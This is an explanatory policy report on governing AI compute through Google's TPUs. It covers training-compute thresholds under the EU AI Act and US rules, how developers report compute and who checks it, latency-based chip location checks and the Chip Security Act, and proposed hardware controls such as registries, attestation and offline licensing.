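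A training threshold counts operations wherever they happen, so it applies equally to a model trained across several sites. But spreading the work out could have let a company avoid the cluster threshold in Biden's executive order, which counted only machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter". Suppose Google put two Ironwood pods in each of five data centers and linked them for one job. Together the pods would have a peak speed of 4.25 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second, more than four times the threshold, but each site would reach only 8.5 × 10^19, which is below it.

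The same wording appeared in the order's plan for cloud providers to report foreign customers. Until Commerce chose its own criteria, a model had to exceed 10^26 operations and be trained on a single-site cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second to be covered. If Google had spread a foreign customer's training job across those five sites, the model would not have met the second condition, however large it was. The remote access rule of November 2026 handles this case better because it adds up data centers that work as a unified whole.

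### Who reports, and who checks

Under the European and state laws, the duty falls on the model's developer, whether it owns, buys or rents its TPUs. Google is responsible for Gemini, Anthropic for Claude and Meta for its own models. This fills the largest gap in know-your-customer rules, which do little when a company trains models on its own chips.

But the developer also supplies the numbers. A provider that rents out TPUs could partly check them. The customer in the earlier example, who rented 2,048 Ironwood chips for 30 days, could have performed at most 2.4 × 10^25 8-bit operations. At 40% utilization, the total would be about 9.8 × 10^24, just below the European threshold. Google's bill would show that the customer might have exceeded the threshold, but determining whether it did would require the customer's training logs. For TPUs that the developer owns, a regulator would have only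 the developer's logs, unless the hardware can produce some proof of how it was used.

The Commission has been able to investigate developers and enforce their duties since August 2, 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) says it can demand information and access to models, order changes, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent developers the first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for those with systemic-risk models. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

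The office's evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), which is small for the job. In an open letter in November, several campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By then the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, so it is at least using its powers to request information.

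### Is training compute a good enough proxy?

According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities but considers it the best approach for now. The reasons for using it are mainly practical. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that compute is objective and that a regulator can act on it before dangerous capabilities appear. Tests of a model's capabilities measure the danger more directly, but the model has to be trained first.

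Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, thinks this relies too heavily on compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that thresholds written into law are shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". This is a strong argument against treating every model below a threshold as safe. It is a weaker argument against using the threshold to decide which developers must answer questions, especially in Europe, where a developer can contest the result and the Commission can designate smaller models.

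The threshold also has to fall as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a capability takes one Ironwood pod 68 days to train today, the same pod would need about 23 days a year from now at the slow end of that range, and just over one day at the fast end. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but eventually it would have to monitor clusters too small to find. Restricting compute might slow this decline, because researchers also need chips to develop better algorithms, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out.

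In Europe, though, much of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted to spare local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* now describes the figure as "currently under review".

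These demands conflict because they serve different purposes. A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models of the day should rise as developers use more compute, while one meant to catch every model that could help someone build a weapon should fall as algorithms improve. The AI Act is closer to the first purpose, since it defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission does not read this as a fixed level. A model that would have alarmed regulators in 2026 could therefore be free of the extra duties in 2029 only because other models had overtaken it.

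Thresholds are harder to apply to compute used after training. A finished model can often give better answers if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 training operations may need only 10^24 if the model uses more compute when it runs. One Ironwood pod could complete the smaller training run in about 16 hours. None of the existing threshold laws that the paper reviews imposes a duty based on compute used after training.

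*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that combines training compute and inference compute (the compute used to run the model) in a weighted sum of their logarithms. The formula is simple but hard to apply, because the right weighting may differ from task to task and a developer cannot know before release how much compute users will use. If the model's weights are public, the developer may never know. The company whose chips run the model has better records, and for rented TPUs that is usually Google. A law that counted inference would therefore probably have to put duties on whoever operates the chips as well as on the developer.

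## Can rules be built into TPU hardware?

When a company trains a model on its own TPUs, a regulator has little evidence of how much computing the company did beyond the company's own logs. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of a chip, or of its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it), that report how people use the chip or restrict what it can do. They are meant to provide better evidence or to enforce a limit directly. Sastry and colleagues describe several, but they consider the ones meant for enforcement highly speculative and warn that some ideas still need fundamental research.

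Other researchers have been more hopeful. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers point out that many chips already contain the basic parts needed to enforce rules. iPhones use them to block unauthorized apps, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. But Google owns those chips and wants the checks to work, while a company trying to evade a rule would want them to fail and could tamper with the hardware in its own building for as long as it liked.

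### A register of chips

An international chip registry would be the simplest mechanism. Every chip would have a unique identifier, the manufacturer would record the first owner, and later owners would report when they sold or scrapped it. A government or international body would keep the list and could send inspectors to count the chips. The registry would record who owns a chip but not what they do with it, and it would not block anything. It could start with ordinary serial numbers. A secret key fixed in each chip at the factory would be harder to fake than a serial number, because the chip could prove its identity by signing a message with the key.

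TPUs suit a registry quite well because they all come from Google, and regulators could check the entries against the manufacturers' production records. For the TPUs that Google keeps, a registry would replace outside estimates with a count, but it would not show which ones train Gemini. It would be more useful when Google sells TPUs, because each transfer would show a regulator whose records to ask for next.

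### Where is the chip?

Smuggling has made chip location the most urgent of these questions. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* described vendors openly selling export-controlled H100s at a market in Shenzhen. On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

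The usual proposal for checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

maximum distance in kilometers = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A signal in fiber can travel at most about 100 kilometers and back in a millisecond, so a reply that takes 4 milliseconds must come from within about 400 kilometers. A cautious regulator would use 150 kilometers per millisecond, the limit for light in a vacuum. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there to a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds over fiber. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a fast reply is good evidence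 that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. The check locates the chip's key, so it locates the chip only if the key stays inside it.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, says location checks are accurate to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but perhaps not from Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait.

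Of the mechanisms that need more than paperwork, location verification is the closest to general use. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions a demonstration on H100s. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialize in AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool combines server data with communication delays and covers more than 100,000 GPUs (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement.

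The same method could work for TPUs, though it might locate them only indirectly. A TPU connects to the data center network through a host server, so a check that used a key in the host would locate that server, not the chips attached to it. TPUs are probably also less attractive to smugglers. A GPU server is useful by itself and runs software that nearly every AI developer knows, while a large TPU system needs Google's own networking and compilers.

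### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, 2025).

Later versions are looser. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) made location pings one of several options, which also included periodic audits at the buyer's site and periodic certification by an American company that keeps continuous control of the chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows Commerce a year and requires only techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" inspections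 need not be random, so a company could move chips before the inspectors arrived. Rehman is a blogger with no legal background, but the point is fair, and nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

The industry has disputed whether tracking is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not put this in writing or comment on his account, but its announcement about Fleet Intelligence two weeks later suggests he was right.

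Supporters want to pass the act as part of the annual defense bill. An amendment that Huizenga (2026) offered in June would have the Commerce Department first assess possible mechanisms and incentives for companies to adopt them. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding the act and two other export-control bills. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval needed, but Congress has yet to vote on the final package. One of the other bills would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Ironwood is about as fast as a Blackwell chip, so the ban would presumably cover it.

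If the final text keeps the certification option, Google could certify the TPUs in its own data center in Singapore without adding anything to the hardware. A Singaporean company that bought the same TPUs would need audits, pings or another method Commerce accepted. The requirement would not cover TPUs that stay in the United States, whether Google keeps them or sells them to Meta, because the act applies to exports and transfers abroad.

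### What Google's security chips can prove

Google already has some of the hardware that a more ambitious scheme would need. Its servers contain Titan, a Google-designed security chip that checks a machine's firmware before the machine starts and gives the machine a cryptographic identity. Other computers can then request an attestation, a signed statement identifying the machine and the software it has loaded.

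Private AI Compute, a service Google introduced in November 2025, uses attestation to protect personal data. It runs Gemini models on TPUs for tasks too demanding for a phone. Before the phone sends anything, it checks that the servers are running the correct software. Google designed the system so that even its engineers could not read the data.

A statement that the servers loaded an approved program can assure users that the software will not leak their messages to Google, but it doesn't show a regulator, for instance, that a training run stayed below 10^25 operations. Google could add a program that counts operations and signs the total, but the regulator would also need to know that the count included every chip. If only 4,000 of the 9,216 chips working on a job reported, the job would look less than half its real size. Google also designs Titan and writes the firmware, so unless someone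 else inspected the code or held some of the keys, Google would be vouching for itself.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check the training itself. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model's weights. The developer would later give an inspector a record of the training run, and the inspector would repeat short stretches of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. This would reveal much more than an attestation of the software, but the method is still being researched, and the developer would have to trust the inspector with valuable secrets.

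### Why a pod's edge is not a limit

A government could try to prevent large training runs, rather than measure them, by limiting the links between chips. A 2024 study from the RAND Corporation, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, calls one version of this a "fixed set". The manufacturer assigns each chip to a small group, whose members can exchange data at full speed. Links to chips outside the group are too slow for training a large model across groups. The manufacturer holds the keys that define the group, and the owner cannot change them.

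A TPU pod somewhat resembles a fixed set because its fastest links connect at most 9,216 chips, but Google chose that boundary for engineering reasons, and pods can still work together over the data center network, as they have for Gemini. A pod is also far too large to serve as the limit, since a full Ironwood pod can pass the European Union's threshold in about a week. A 64-chip cube would need about 2.7 years, so a fixed set would have to be closer to the size of a cube, with much slower connections to other cubes.

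Even a limit on communication between cubes might not prevent large training runs. Developers often split training among groups of chips that each have their own copy of the model, learn from different data, and regularly exchange their changes. For a model with 200 billion parameters at 16 bits each, one exchange is about 400 gigabytes, which would take 400 seconds if each cube were limited to 1 gigabyte per second. If each training step takes 10 seconds, the run would take about 41 times as long with an exchange after every step, but only 8% longer with one every 500 steps. Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2023 that a method called DiLoCo could train language models with about 500 times less communication, though in small experiments. A tight limit would also hurt customers who need many linked chips just to run a large model.

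No TPU on the market has such a limit. Google would have to design it into a new system and would lose one of the TPU's main selling points.

### Licenses and shared keys

The RAND study's other mechanism, offline licensing, would limit how much work a chip can do before its owner needs permission to continue. A licensing body signs a digital license for a particular chip, and the chip checks the signature and counts down its allowance without needing to be online. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner loads a new license.

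A license for 10^21 operations would last an Ironwood chip 6.3 days at 40% utilization and 8-bit precision. A full pod would perform about 9.2 × 10^24 operations in that time, just short of the European threshold. But it is hard to distinguish on the chip between training a model and answering search queries, so both would use up the allowance. Google would need a new license for every chip used in Search about once a week, or some reliable way to exempt that work.

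Whoever signs the licenses has a lot of power. Multiparty control would divide it, for example by requiring signatures from any two of Google, the owner and a regulator. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), James Petrie and colleagues propose a more adaptable system, in which a separate processor beside the AI chip would monitor its work and enforce rules that several parties could agree to update. A secure enclosure would protect both chips from tampering.

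These designs are much further from use than location checks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a "pause button" that relies on offline licensing and caps on operations, but concedes that not all its hardware mechanisms are ready to deploy. Google is better placed than most companies to try them, because it designs the chip, the surrounding system and much of the software.

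### Who needs the hardware

Google can already cut off customers who rent TPUs, so special hardware would help only if the regulator did not trust Google to report honestly or to act when told. That trust matters more when Google trains its own models, because no outside customer could contradict its records. In both cases, the regulator would need keys or code that Google could not change alone.

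After Google sells TPUs, the hardware has to enforce some of the rules that Google enforced as the operator. Firmware is likely to be the most practical tool. If the systems accept only firmware that Google has signed, Google could add a location check in an update and refuse further support to buyers who did not install it. But buyers could delay installing it, and an update could not add a secret key or a protective casing that the hardware lacks. Large buyers would also influence which controls Google adopts. Meta might accept a location check, but it would be very unlikely to run its main products on chips that Google could turn off remotely.

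### Security, cost and trust

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could make American chips less secure. Supporters reply in the CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. That is an overstatement, because the passage they quote only bars reading the act as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, so a chipmaker could still add one. The risks differ a lot between mechanisms. A compromised location check gives the regulator a false location, while a compromised remote off switch could stop a whole data center.

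Cost also depends on how much new hardware is needed. Nvidia can offer its location tool for free because it mostly uses existing equipment. A monitoring processor or tamper-resistant enclosure would mean redesigning the system and waiting for a new generation of chips, and older chips would remain in use for years.

Privacy is a minor issue for location checks, because data centers are hard to hide and the checks only locate chips to within 20 miles. Records of the chips' work could reveal when a company is training its next model and how large that model is. To limit this, a system could report only whether a job crossed a threshold, though the chips would still have to collect the underlying data. Sastry and colleagues recommend using compute controls only for risks that justify acting in advance, and periodically reviewing which technologies the controls cover.

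A government that could refuse licenses might also abuse that power to win a trade dispute or punish a company it disliked. Requiring signatures from several parties makes this harder, but it also lets more parties block legitimate work.

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in one of its chips, and pointed to American proposals for tracking. A year later, Beijing denounced the plan to put chip controls in the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Google is not pursuing the Chinese market, but buyers in India or the Gulf might have similar doubts. Google could ease some of these doubts by letting buyers inspect the code and by limiting the feature to location. This would be easier if the law required the same of Nvidia, because buyers could not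 then avoid the check by choosing GPUs.
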